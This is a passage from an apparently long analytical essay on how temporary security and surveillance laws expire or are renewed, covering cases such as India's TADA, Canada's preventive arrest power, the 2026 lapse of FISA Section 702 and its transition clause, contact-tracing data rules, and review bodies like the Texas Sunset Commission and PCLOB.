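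By then the law had hurt both parties. Republicans blamed an independent counsel's report for damaging President George H. W. Bush just before he lost the 1992 election, and Democrats had endured Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton. Starr himself told Congress to let the law expire, "a point of rare agreement" with the Clinton administration (Los Angeles Times, 1999). The Justice Department then wrote its own rules for appointing special counsels, which the Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsel Law Expiration and the Appointment of "Special Counsels"* describes. Special counsels continued the work but answered to the attorney general. Politicians were able to end this law after it hurt their own side, but gang suspects in Singapore have never had that power over the law used against them.

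India's Terrorist and Disruptive Activities (Prevention) Act, or TADA, began in May 1985 as a two-year response to violence in Punjab. In Lok Sabha (1989), a member of the lower house said that ministers had presented it as "only a temporary measure" but that practically all the states had applied it. Parliament kept it in force for ten years. On the day it lapsed, 23 May 1995, members debated a replacement, as recorded in Rajya Sabha's *The Criminal Law (Amendment) Bill, 1995* (1995). P. Upendra said that most state chief ministers and the major opposition parties would have backed another extension. He thought the government had let the law lapse because of public anger at its misuse against innocent people. K. Rahman Khan added that minorities had lost confidence in the police.

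Nobody in the government claimed that the harm had receded. An official statement read out in the same debate said that terrorism had spread from Punjab, Kashmir and the north-east to other parts of the country. If ministers believed that, they ended TADA because its burden had become intolerable. That is a legitimate reason under the keep-or-end condition, but not the one people usually have in mind when they attach an expiry date.

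The replacement bill never came to a vote, so India had no special national law of this kind for seven years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an assault on the Indian parliament, India passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act (POTA), which took over many of TADA's provisions, according to Commercial Law Publishers' *Genesis and Evolution of Anti Terrorism and Allied Laws in India*. Parliament repealed POTA in 2004 but moved key parts of it into the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act of 1967, which has no expiry date. These included the offence of supporting a terrorist organisation, which Tamil Nadu had used against the opposition politician Vaiko, according to PUDR's *Obsessive Pursuit* (2005). In 2008, after the attacks in Mumbai, parliament added strict bail rules and detention of up to 180 days before charge, both of which TADA had included. It did not restore TADA's rule that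 courts could accept confessions made to police officers.

In December 2001, Canada's parliament temporarily allowed judges to compel witnesses to answer questions about terrorism (investigative hearings) and police to hold suspects for up to three days without charge (preventive arrest). On 27 February 2007, two days before both powers were due to expire, opposition members defeated a three-year extension by 159 votes to 124 (Centre for Constitutional Studies, *House of Commons Votes Not to Extend Anti-Terror Provisions*, 2007). A Senate committee had recommended the extension only five days earlier, and a House subcommittee had not finished its report (openparliament.ca, *An Act to amend the Criminal Code*). The government had no time to offer changes that might have won over its opponents.

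The Canadian government spent the next six years trying to bring the powers back. In a debate recorded by openparliament.ca (2012), a government speaker said the lack of past use did not prove that police would never need them. That argument is fair for a power meant for rare attacks, but it would also justify keeping any unused power. Parliament restored both powers in 2013 with a five-year limit.

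Preventive arrest lapsed again in October 2018. A 2019 Act revived it and repealed investigative hearings, which had been under the same expiry clause. To avoid the muddle of 2007, parliament required a committee to review the power and report at least a year before it expired. No committee began the review. With no review to consider, nobody proposed an extension, and the power ended on 21 June 2024. Department of Justice Canada's *Annual Report by the Attorney General of Canada Concerning Recognizance with Conditions* says that the police never used the power, but that the attorney general still considers it important.

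### What separates the two groups

Publicity seems to explain only partly why some powers ended and others were renewed. Scandal surrounded TADA, the bulk phone records and Starr's investigation, while British renewals went through almost unnoticed. But most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers became permanent despite plenty of public attention in 2005, when librarians' protests gave Section 215 the nickname "the library provision". Canada's preventive arrest power ended in 2024 because a committee did not do its job, and the American powers lapsed in 2020 while the country was preoccupied with a pandemic.

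Cross-party opposition fits more of the cases. Senators from both parties blocked the extensions of 2015, and both parties had tired of independent counsels by 1999. In Singapore and Britain, governments with secure majorities won every vote in the table. The best evidence comes from Canada, because the powers and the arguments for them hardly changed between 2007 and 2013. The Conservative government had a minority when it lost the vote in 2007 and a majority when it brought the powers back. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the 2013 law passed ten days after the Boston Marathon bombing. India does not fit if Upendra was right that the government could have found the votes.

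This explanation is also somewhat circular, because a power that needs a vote to continue will lapse when too few people vote for it. It becomes useful if we ask in advance whether the power's supporters control every vote they need. One party controls those votes in Singapore, but one party rarely does in Washington, and the veto analysis implies that opponents can then block renewal.

Every power in the table had an expiry date, so the need to hold a vote cannot explain the difference between the two groups. The kind of vote does seem to affect what happens next. American renewals are ordinary bills that members can amend, so in 2015 opponents could demand a narrower power. Legislators could only accept or reject the British orders and the Canadian motion of 2007 as a whole. A legislator who thinks a power is useful but too broad will usually vote to renew it, and if she does refuse, a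 useful part may lapse with the rest.

It is harder to test whether powers end because a substitute is available. Phone companies took over the records in 2015, the Justice Department took over special prosecutions in 1999, and control orders were ready when Britain gave up detention. Ministers presumably find it easier to give up a power when they have another. But some substitute nearly always exists, and people look for it mainly after a power has ended. Critics of the lone wolf provision argued from the start that ordinary criminal warrants could serve the same purpose, yet Congress renewed it nine times. Disuse is no better an explanation, since Canada let an unused arrest power lapse while Australia kept ASIO's unused detention power for seventeen years.

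None of the legislatures established that the danger had passed before the powers lapsed. The closest argument came in Singapore, where members said that the crimes were under control, but parliament renewed the law.

### How far the count can be trusted

A handful of famous laws is a poor basis for estimating how often powers expire. Writers remember a lapse because it is unusual, or a fifteenth renewal because it strikes them as absurd, but overlook a law that a parliament quietly extended twice. The rate also depends heavily on single cases. Excluding Singapore raises the share of expiry dates that ended in a lapse from about one in six to one in four.

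How often expiry dates appear to have ended security powers depends on which cases are counted. Britain once allowed police to hold terrorism suspects for 28 days before charge, but ministers let that limit fall back to 14 days in January 2011. The Protect America Act, the forerunner of Section 702, lapsed for about five months in 2008. Australia, by contrast, has kept control orders since creating them in 2005. They are due to expire on 7 December 2026, and a bill described in *Bolstering Australia's Counter-Terrorism Laws* (Rowland and Burne, 2026) would extend them for three more years. The opposition supports the bill. The main objection from one of its members, Leeser (2026), was that the government had created a "false urgency" by waiting until August to ask for the extension.

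There are so few cases and so many possible explanations that some combination of explanations will always fit. The cases can refute a simple rule, such as the claim that security powers never expire or that publicity is enough to end them, but they can't show how much each factor matters.

*Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018) examines how the Knesset, Israel's parliament, makes temporary laws. These rose from 3.49% of all laws in the first Knesset, elected in 1949, to 15.41% in the nineteenth, which sat until 2015. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, contrary to the common view that such laws rarely do.

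This finding covers laws on every subject, so it does not show how often security powers have ended. A temporary law may expire because it has done a single job, such as adjusting one year's budget, or because a permanent law has replaced it. The people affected by a detention power would not consider it ended if a permanent law had replaced the temporary one.

Bar-Siman-Tov's other main result, which bears more directly on whether expiry dates lead to better decisions, is a significant gap between the theory of temporary laws and the Knesset's practice. Supporters often describe these laws as experiments that a legislature evaluates before renewing. In the Knesset, expiry dates ended laws much more reliably than they produced evidence about them. The Canadian lapse of 2024 and the British renewals fit the same pattern.

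This may be partly because legislators often add an expiry date to settle an argument. In *The political turmoil*, an Israeli news report by Shomrim, Bar-Siman-Tov said that ministers sometimes use temporary laws to get past disagreements within the government. A minister who wanted the date only to secure a colleague's vote has little reason to fund an evaluation afterwards. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) argues that legislators should not use expiry dates merely to overcome opposition to a bill. By that standard, the three-year limit that won the Australian opposition's support for ASIO's powers was a misuse of an expiry date.

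## What keeps running after the law expires

A law can expire on schedule while the monitoring it authorised continues. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapsed on 12 June 2026, after years of warnings that this would leave American intelligence agencies blind. Five months later, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the agencies were not collecting substantially fewer foreign communications. A court approval from March was still in force, and Congress had written the law so that such approvals would remain valid after it expired.

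### How Section 702 worked

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, let intelligence agencies make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be outside the country. Ordinary FISA surveillance requires a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 instead required one approval a year, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote a certification setting out how the agencies would choose targets, handle information about Americans and search what they had collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, could demand changes or approve the certification for up to a year. The government then sent directives to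 the companies, and the agencies picked targets without going back to a judge. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Congress mostly argues about how the law affects Americans. If a target in Karachi writes to a cousin in Ohio, the agencies can keep the message, and the FBI can later search the database for the cousin's name without a warrant. By the FBI's count, it made 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Privacy advocates in both parties accept the foreign collection but want a judge to approve these searches.

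### How the law came to lapse

Section 702 had an expiry date from the start. Congress extended it in 2012 and 2018, attached a four-month extension to the annual defence bill in December 2023, and renewed it for two years in April 2024. Before the 2024 vote, the Biden administration asked the court for a new one-year approval. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, complained that this would allow surveillance to continue even if Congress refused to renew the law.

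On 17 March 2026 the court again gave its approval first, about a month before the law was due to expire. Congress could not agree on a long renewal, so in April it passed a ten-day extension. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the power until April 2029, with more internal checks on FBI searches but apparently no warrant requirement, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter article that draws on other outlets' reporting. The next day the Senate passed a second short extension, to 12 June, by unanimous consent, and the House agreed. Bloomberg Government's *S. 4465, 6-Week FISA Extension* (2026) covers that bill. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House's long renewal.

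President Trump then lost most of his remaining Democratic votes by choosing Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. Democratic leaders said they would not negotiate until he reversed the choice. On 11 June the House rejected a further extension of less than three weeks by 198 votes to 218 and left for a recess, as Roll Call reported in *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 expired the next day.

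### The transition clause, step by step

The 2008 law that created Section 702 also contains the transition clause that now applies. It works like this:

1. Any order, authorisation or directive in force on the day of repeal stays valid until its own expiry date. The March certification lasts a year, so collection under it can continue until 17 March 2027.
2. Until then, the old rules still govern that collection, and the court still supervises it.
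3. Companies that received directives still have to obey them or challenge them in court. The law continues to protect those that obey from lawsuits by their customers.
4. When the certification runs out, the government has to go back to seeking individual orders for most targets, unless Congress has passed a new law.

Before the lapse, senior members of Congress doubted that this would work. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said companies would lose their protection from lawsuits, but the clause expressly preserves it. Jim Himes, the committee's top Democrat, said the idea that a certification could outlive the law had "never been tested in court".

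Himes was right about the present clause, but a court had ruled on similar wording in 2008. The Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702, expired while the government was trying to make a company comply with a directive. The surveillance court held that the directive was still valid and that the court could still enforce it. An appeals court upheld the result but did not discuss whether the lower court had kept its jurisdiction. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a briefing from an opponent of warrantless searches, identifies the company as Yahoo and adds that Congress strengthened the transition clause after the case. A company that refused a directive today could be fined $250,000 a day or more, and it would have to persuade the court to read the current clause more narrowly than the older, less clear one.

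The clause lets the government influence how long a programme outlasts its law, because the government decides when to apply for the next certification. If Congress had let Section 702 expire in April as scheduled, collection could have continued for almost eleven months. If the court had approved a certification on the last day, collection could have continued for a full year. The police in the invented city could likewise renew every tracking order on the day before the bylaw expired. Legislators could prevent this by letting no order outlast its law by more than, say, 90 days. An agency would then have less time to move its most important targets to individual orders, so it would need to start before the vote.

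Unlike the Section 702 clause, the PATRIOT Act's exception for investigations that began before its powers lapsed has no time limit, at least in the earlier version quoted in emptywheel's blog post *Yes, the Government Does Spy Under Grandfathered Approvals*. An old investigation can therefore use the expired powers for as long as it stays open, which could be decades if its subject is a lasting organisation. However, the Section 702 clause preserves far more surveillance in the first year.

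### Five months without the law

Before the vote, supporters of Section 702 described a lapse as an emergency. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that roughly 65% of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on the power. Clayton's testimony in November was much milder. He reported no sharp decline, which is credible because he wants Congress to renew the law and a decline would have helped his case. He argued instead that companies might start to refuse. In June, Proton, which sells encrypted email, had written on its blog that some carriers had privately warned they would stop cooperating. If any did, the effect on the total was evidently small.

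The lapse does not show that the United States can do without Section 702, because the monitoring continued. A government learns something about fires only if it actually switches off monitoring at the 50 warehouses. Clayton's testimony is good evidence that the transition clause works, but it is almost no evidence about the programme's value.

Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, took a middle position in a radio story carried by Michigan Public (2026). He said the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could reduce to zero. His assessment of the risk has held up well, but his second claim is too broad. Renewing a power can nearly always reduce some risk, whatever burden the power places on people, so Congress would have to renew nearly every security law on whatever terms the government offered.

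A real test could begin in March 2027, but the government might look for another legal basis before then. On 6 June the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees wrote to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. They urged him to have the agencies identify targets they might lose and find other ways to collect on them, and, if necessary, to have an executive order drafted to fill the gap.

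Congress also lacks public evidence about the burden. The surveillance court's March 2026 ruling is still secret, but WIRED reported that the court had objected to filters in the agencies' search tools that analysts could use to pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. If that is correct, the official count of searches may be too low, and part of its apparent fall since 2022 may reflect unrecorded searches. In April the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked the government to publish the ruling within 15 days. The government missed a legal deadline in September, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026), and had not published the ruling by early December. A rule that barred renewal until such evidence was public would have given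 officials a strong reason to release it.

### Who used the deadline, and for what

The expiry date arguably gave critics of warrantless searches leverage. Leaders in Congress wanted a long renewal but could not get one. Nineteen Republicans voted against the June extension, including Thomas Massie, who objected that it had no warrant requirement. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has opposed the searches for years, said in November that he had never felt so close to real reform.

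But the lapse itself had more to do with Pulte. The Congressional Record, in which the U.S. Congress prints its debates, shows that House leaders brought up the June extension under a motion to suspend the rules, which needs two-thirds of the votes. With 416 members voting, 139 could block it. Nineteen Republicans voted against it, as did 199 other members, nearly all of them Democrats, so the Democrats had enough votes to defeat it alone. The Republicans would have mattered more under an ordinary majority vote, because the bill would have passed by 217 to 199 with their support. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called it "a show vote" that Republican leaders knew they would lose. Sledge (2026) reports in *Senate Democrats Aren't Happy About Trump's Spy Law Ultimatum* that Democrats in the Senate had thought they were on a "glide path" to renewal until Trump paused Clayton's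 nomination.

Clayton was director by November, which met the condition Democrats had set in June, but Congress had still not renewed the lapsed Section 702. By then the main obstacle was again the warrant requirement rather than the dispute over the director.

The expiry date helped a president with an unrelated bill as much as a senator who wanted better safeguards, and each side could accuse the other of using the programme as leverage. Democrats refused to extend a surveillance law because of an appointment, although they could reasonably answer that the appointee would have had access to Americans' messages. Trump, by contrast, announced on 17 June that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill. The Brennan Center accused congressional leaders of exaggerating the danger of a lapse to push through a bill that nobody could amend.

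The transition clause reduced the pressure on both sides to compromise. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found in July that Congress had lost its sense of urgency, probably in part because collection was continuing. This helped the critics, because members could refuse an extension without much fear of being blamed for an attack the following week. But the government was losing little, so it had no pressing reason to offer the critics a warrant requirement. In 2015, by contrast, when the bulk phone-records programme faced an actual shutdown, the Senate passed a narrower law within two days.

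### The attempt to renew before the new Congress

After the November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of the House and Senate from January, supporters of Section 702 hurried to renew it. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that "a very different 702" would emerge in 2027, as Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Republican Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed that a renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill.

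In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), a coalition of 27 groups objected that Congress should not use a bill like the defence bill to avoid a proper debate. The objection is strong because negotiators from the two chambers write the bill's final text, and a member who wants a warrant requirement could then do little except vote against the whole bill. The heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general, however, told Congress that delay would put American lives at risk. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, reports that they asked for action by 9 December.

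Some supporters also fear that a renewal early in 2027 would leave too little time to get new court orders before 17 March. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center disagrees. She argues that once the government applies for new certifications, the existing ones stay in force until the court rules. That would solve the problem of a late renewal, but it is less clear that an application could keep the programme going if Congress passed nothing, since the Congressional Research Service expects the government to need individual orders once the certification ends.

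By 4 December Congress had not restored Section 702. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that negotiators were finishing the defence bill and leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill. Existing funding was due to run out after 11 December. It was still uncertain whether either bill would include the surveillance power.

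### The data left behind

Even if collection stops in March 2027, the agencies will keep the messages they already have. Crawford confirmed in June that the Section 702 database would remain searchable. Under procedures the NSA has published in past years, it could keep most messages for up to five years after the certification behind them expired. If that rule still applies, analysts in 2032 could be searching messages collected under the last certification, including any from the person in Ohio whose cousin was a target.

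Two contact-tracing apps from the coronavirus pandemic show how much the rules for stored data matter. Both used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, so that health officials could warn people who had been close to someone infected.

Australia launched its app, COVIDSafe, in April 2020, and parliament passed a law to protect the data the following month. Misusing the data became a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The law overrode any other Australian law that would have allowed such use, so police could not get the data with an ordinary warrant, except to investigate breaches of the privacy rules themselves. It also required the health minister to set an end date once he was satisfied that the app was no longer needed or no longer likely to be effective. After that date, the government could not collect more data and had to delete the central store as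 soon as reasonably practicable and tell users it had done so. The minister ended the scheme in August 2022.

Singapore had launched TraceTogether a month before COVIDSafe. Ministers assured the public that officials would use the data only for contact tracing, and by the end of 2020 most residents had the app or a small token that did the same job. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them demand any data they needed. They had already used this power to obtain the data in a murder case. The minister who had given the earlier assurance admitted that he had not been thinking of the code. This function creep required no new law, because the police power predated the app. After public anger, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime in February 2021.

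The two schemes differed because of the law more than the technology or the intentions of the people in charge. Singapore's ministers had made a promise, but a general police power overrode it, while Australia's parliament had disabled such powers in advance. Western Australia had its own check-in app, which the COVIDSafe law did not cover, and police obtained the app's data for a murder investigation before the state parliament banned the practice in June 2021.

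COVIDSafe was also an easy scheme to end. It had cost about A$21 million and, according to the minister who closed it, had found only two infected people whom ordinary contact tracing had missed. Hardly anyone wanted to keep it, and its data would have been of limited use to detectives. A deletion rule is harder to uphold when the data are valuable, as they are in the Section 702 database.

Deleting the main database may not remove every copy either. In November 2020 the official who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies reported that they had picked up some COVIDSafe data by accident while lawfully collecting other material, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. A database may also have backups, and analysts may have copied parts of it into case files or used it to draw up lists of suspects. A duty to delete "the database" would not cover any of these.

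### What a complete ending covers

A complete ending has to deal separately with powers, orders, data and equipment. For the number-plate cameras in the invented city, it might look like this:

| What has to end | What the law could require | What may happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | No other law may be used to run the cameras or obtain their data | Police rely on a general power, as in Singapore |
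| Orders | No tracking order lasts more than 90 days after expiry | Police renew every order on the last day |
| Data | Police delete the file, copies and backups, and an outside auditor checks | The file stays open to searches, as with Section 702 |
| Equipment | The city removes the cameras or disconnects them | A later council can restart the programme at little cost |

The city council could not write the first of these rules, because a bylaw cannot override a national law on police powers. Parliament would have to write it, as Australia's did for COVIDSafe.

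Under these rules, the city will have to buy new cameras if robberies return, and it will have no old records to search. Legislators may reasonably keep equipment in storage if it would be slow to replace and the danger could return quickly, provided that nobody can use it without a new vote.

Deletion can also harm the people who were watched. A driver whom police wrongly tracked for six months may need the records to prove it, and a court may need them to hear an appeal. The law could let an independent body keep, for a fixed number of years, a sealed copy of the records needed in such cases, and bar the police from searching it.

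## Review bodies and what their findings change

An auditor who checks that police have deleted a file of number plates is carrying out a small review. In a larger review, the reviewer considers whether a function should exist at all, but the steps are the same. Someone has to start the review, and the reviewer has to get evidence, mostly from the people under review. Someone then writes the findings, which a legislature or minister may or may not have to act on.

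A review can fail at any of these steps. If the police chief in the invented city decides when the auditor may visit, he can choose a quiet month. If the auditor sees only published figures, she will learn how many plates the cameras read but not whether any led to an arrest. The four review bodies below have different weak points.

| | Who starts a review | Evidence | Who writes the findings | What must follow |
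|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Sunset Advisory Commission | The law, usually every 12 years | Agency records and public hearings | Staff, then a commission made up mostly of legislators | The agency closes unless the legislature continues it |
| Britain's terrorism law reviewer | The law, ministers or the reviewer | Secret files, by custom | One independent lawyer | Ministers must put the report before Parliament |
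| Australia's security law monitor | The law, ministers or the monitor | Secret files, by legal power | One independent lawyer | Ministers must put a public version before parliament |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The board, often at the request of Congress or the president | Secret files, by law | Up to five members from both parties | Nothing, beyond publishing what secrecy allows |

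### The Texas Lottery Commission's last review

Texas created its sunset commission in 1977, a year after Colorado passed the first state sunset law. It consists of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public. An agency under review first writes a self-evaluation. The commission's staff investigate and publish a report, the commission holds a hearing and votes on recommendations, and the legislature considers a bill to continue the agency. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to close.

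The Texas Lottery Commission, which ran the state lottery and regulated charitable bingo, nearly closed in 2013 when the House voted down the bill to continue it. The House reversed itself the same day, after members considered how much money schools would lose, and the agency got another twelve years. During that time, a group won a $95 million jackpot by buying almost every possible combination of numbers, which angered many legislators.

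The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that when the staff examined the agency again for the 2025 session, they found that it had often been passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. This time the legislature let the agency's bill fail, and the agency ended. Ticket sales and bingo licensing continued because a separate law moved the lottery and bingo to the state's licensing department. That law also ordered a further, limited review of the lottery in 2028–29.

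Sunset reviews in Texas have led to more mergers and transfers than abolitions. By the Sunset Advisory Commission's count, 603 reviews since 1977 have led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright and to merge or transfer another 54. That is 7% and 9% of reviews, though the share of agencies is higher because many have been reviewed more than once. Outright abolition has also become rarer, with only five since about 2013, when the count stood at 37.

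The commission claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on it. These figures are mostly forecasts made when a bill passes, and little of the money comes from closing agencies. For 2025 the commission predicts net savings of $135 million over five years. Placing prisoners in rehabilitation programmes sooner is expected to save $147 million, so the other changes together are expected to cost money.

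The reviews may matter more for their effect on the people whom agencies regulate. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, they led legislators to drop 68 types of licence, registration and permit, including one for guard dog trainers. More than 100,000 people and businesses had held them. The agencies survived but lost part of their enforcement work.

### Why some states gave up

The threat of closure also makes sunset bills useful to people with other aims. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that interest groups use these bills, which the legislature has to pass, to enlarge government. In 2017 the regular session ended without a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, because the lieutenant governor wanted a special session on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use. Nobody had argued that Texas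 should stop licensing doctors, and legislators saved the board once he got the special session.

Other states found the reviews too much work for too little result. Richard Kearney reported in *Sunset* (1990), a survey of the states' experience, that about a dozen of the 36 states with sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a great deal of legislators' and staff time, and few agencies closed. Most of those that did were small boards, so closing them saved little money. Licensed trades also lobbied hard to keep the boards that shut out their competitors. This is good evidence that sunset laws disappointed people who expected a much smaller government, but weaker evidence against reviewing agencies, because a count of closures leaves out reviews that improve an agency or remove a pointless licence.

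### Reviewers who can read secret files

A review of counter-terrorism powers depends on files that few people may see. Britain has used independent reviewers for this since the 1970s, and since 2006 the law has required an annual report on the country's main terrorism statute. The reviewer is usually a senior barrister with security clearance. Reviewers have no legal power to demand documents, but officials have customarily shown them what they asked for.

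Some recommendations have changed the law quickly. David Anderson, the reviewer from 2011 to 2017, recommended two changes to TPIMs, the restrictions on terrorism suspects. He wanted ministers to regain the power to make suspects move to another town, and to have to meet a higher standard of proof before imposing the restrictions. Parliament made both changes in 2015 but did not adopt his proposal to narrow the legal definition of terrorism. A government can accept a package that gives it a new power more easily than one that only takes powers away, so a high adoption rate would not by itself show that a reviewer restrains the government.

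His predecessor, Lord Carlile, had less success with section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which let police stop and search people without suspicion inside a designated area. A designation lasted at most 28 days, but police in London renewed theirs continuously from 2001. Carlile criticised the overuse of the power in several annual reports. In the year to March 2010, police carried out more than 100,000 of these searches across Britain, and none led to an arrest for terrorism. Ministers curbed the power in July 2010, six months after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it.

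Australia's monitor, a post created in 2010, can summon witnesses and compel them to produce secret documents. Yet stronger access has not guaranteed more influence. The first monitor, Bret Walker, wrote the critical report on ASIO's detention power, but parliament kept the power for another eight years. His successor, Roger Gyles, had more success with a law under which journalists could be jailed for reporting on secret intelligence operations. He recommended treating outsiders more leniently than the officials who leak to them, and parliament amended the law within about a year of his report.

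The monitor's office was easier to end than the detention power. In March 2014 the government introduced a bill to abolish the office as part of a campaign against red tape. It dropped the plan in July, while it was preparing new terrorism laws and needed to reassure people about them.

### Twelve success stories

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) conducted one of the most thorough public tests of a secret programme. In June 2013, a week after newspapers revealed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, thirteen senators from both parties asked the board to investigate. The board could not have done so a year earlier, because all its seats were empty.

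Intelligence agencies had listed 54 cases in which their programmes had "contributed to a success story", and twelve of these involved the phone records. PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) explains that the board's members went through the classified material on all twelve, asking what the records had achieved in each case and whether investigators could have achieved it with narrower requests. They then sorted the cases into seven kinds of benefit, counting some cases more than once.

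| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about a known suspect or plot | 7 |
| Helped investigators decide which leads were urgent | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Helped discover a plot | 0 |
| Helped disrupt a plot | 0 |

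Officials had often defended the phone records program by citing the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered that plot by reading emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The phone records supplied a previously unknown number for one conspirator, but the FBI already knew who he was and how he was connected to the plot. The records arguably exposed a new suspect in only one case, that of a San Diego man who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and PCLOB thought the FBI might have found him without them.

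The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A majority concluded that the programme was illegal and should end. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed ending it and explained why in separate statements.

Their caution is easier to understand if the programme was meant for rare events. A programme that helped stop one plot every five years on average would still have about a 25% chance of helping to stop none in seven years, roughly the period the board examined. The zeros in the table therefore prove less than they seem to. The evidence of duplication is stronger. The agencies chose the twelve cases to show the programme at its best, and even in those the records nearly always repeated what the FBI had learned in other ways.

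The board also sensibly let the intelligence agencies check the facts in its draft without showing them the conclusions, so they could correct errors but not negotiate over what the board concluded.

### A board without a quorum

In January 2025, the White House removed three of the board's four remaining members, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican who worked part-time, as EPIC (2025), a privacy group, reported. The board needs three members to conduct business. Travis LeBlanc, one of those removed, confirmed in Hendrix's *Watching the Watchers* that it cannot act as a board with fewer.

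LeBlanc and Ed Felten, another removed member, sued. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled their removal unlawful because it would leave members "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended that ruling while it considered the case. The two men's lawyer was still arguing the case there in November 2026. The lawyer had to show that Congress meant the board to be independent, and pointed out that Congress had moved it out of the president's office, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*.

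The board's staff have continued to publish under a policy that the full board adopted in October 2024. In April 2026, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire, they reported that the power was highly valuable and that recent reforms were working. They also warned that the FBI might miss threats by searching too rarely for Americans' data. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a critic at the Center for Democracy and Technology who called the publication "a BethCLOB report".

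PCLOB's staff may be right about Section 702, and they have also criticised the agencies. A later report, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, found that the FBI's method of ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and had little influence on where the bureau spent its resources. But in 2014 readers could see where five board members with the same secret evidence had disagreed. That mattered because outsiders cannot check the files, and a board with one member cannot publish a dissent.

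A president can also disable the board by leaving seats empty. The surveillance agencies kept working while it had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and after departures left it without a quorum again in early 2017. Members hurried to finish a classified report on the CIA before they left, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

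### Counting every surveillance power together

These reviewers usually examine one power or programme at a time. But officials may have access to the same person's phone records, bank details and flight bookings under separate laws, each of which seems tolerable alone. In March 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a law that made phone companies store records of everyone's calls. It held that legislators considering such a law must take account of existing data collections. The legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel developed this into the idea of an *Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*, roughly a "total account of surveillance".

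In *Entwicklung eines periodischen Überwachungsbarometers für Deutschland*, Poscher and Kilchling of the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg set out to measure the real burden of surveillance. They started with a list of the main powers that give officials access to data about private individuals. The next steps are to count how often officials use each power, weight the counts by how intrusive the power is, and add them up.

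*Überwachungsbarometer* (Poscher, 2021) shows the calculation for interception, which lets police listen to calls or read messages, and for access to traffic data, which records who contacted whom and when. Each thousand interception orders adds three points to the year's score, and each thousand traffic-data orders adds one, with both counts rounded up to the next thousand. The last row below repeats the calculation with equal weights.

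| | 2008 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception orders | 16,463 | 23,061 | 18,225 |
| Traffic-data orders | 13,904 | 17,599 | 27,405 |
| Score, interception weighted 3 | 65 | 90 | 85 |
| Score, equal weights | 31 | 42 | 47 |

The burden fell slightly between 2012 and 2019 with Poscher's weights, but rose by about an eighth with equal weights. The trend reverses when an interception counts about twice as much as a traffic-data order, and we can't determine by measurement whether the right figure is above or below two. The number of orders is also only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since one order for the records of a phone mast can cover everyone who was nearby.

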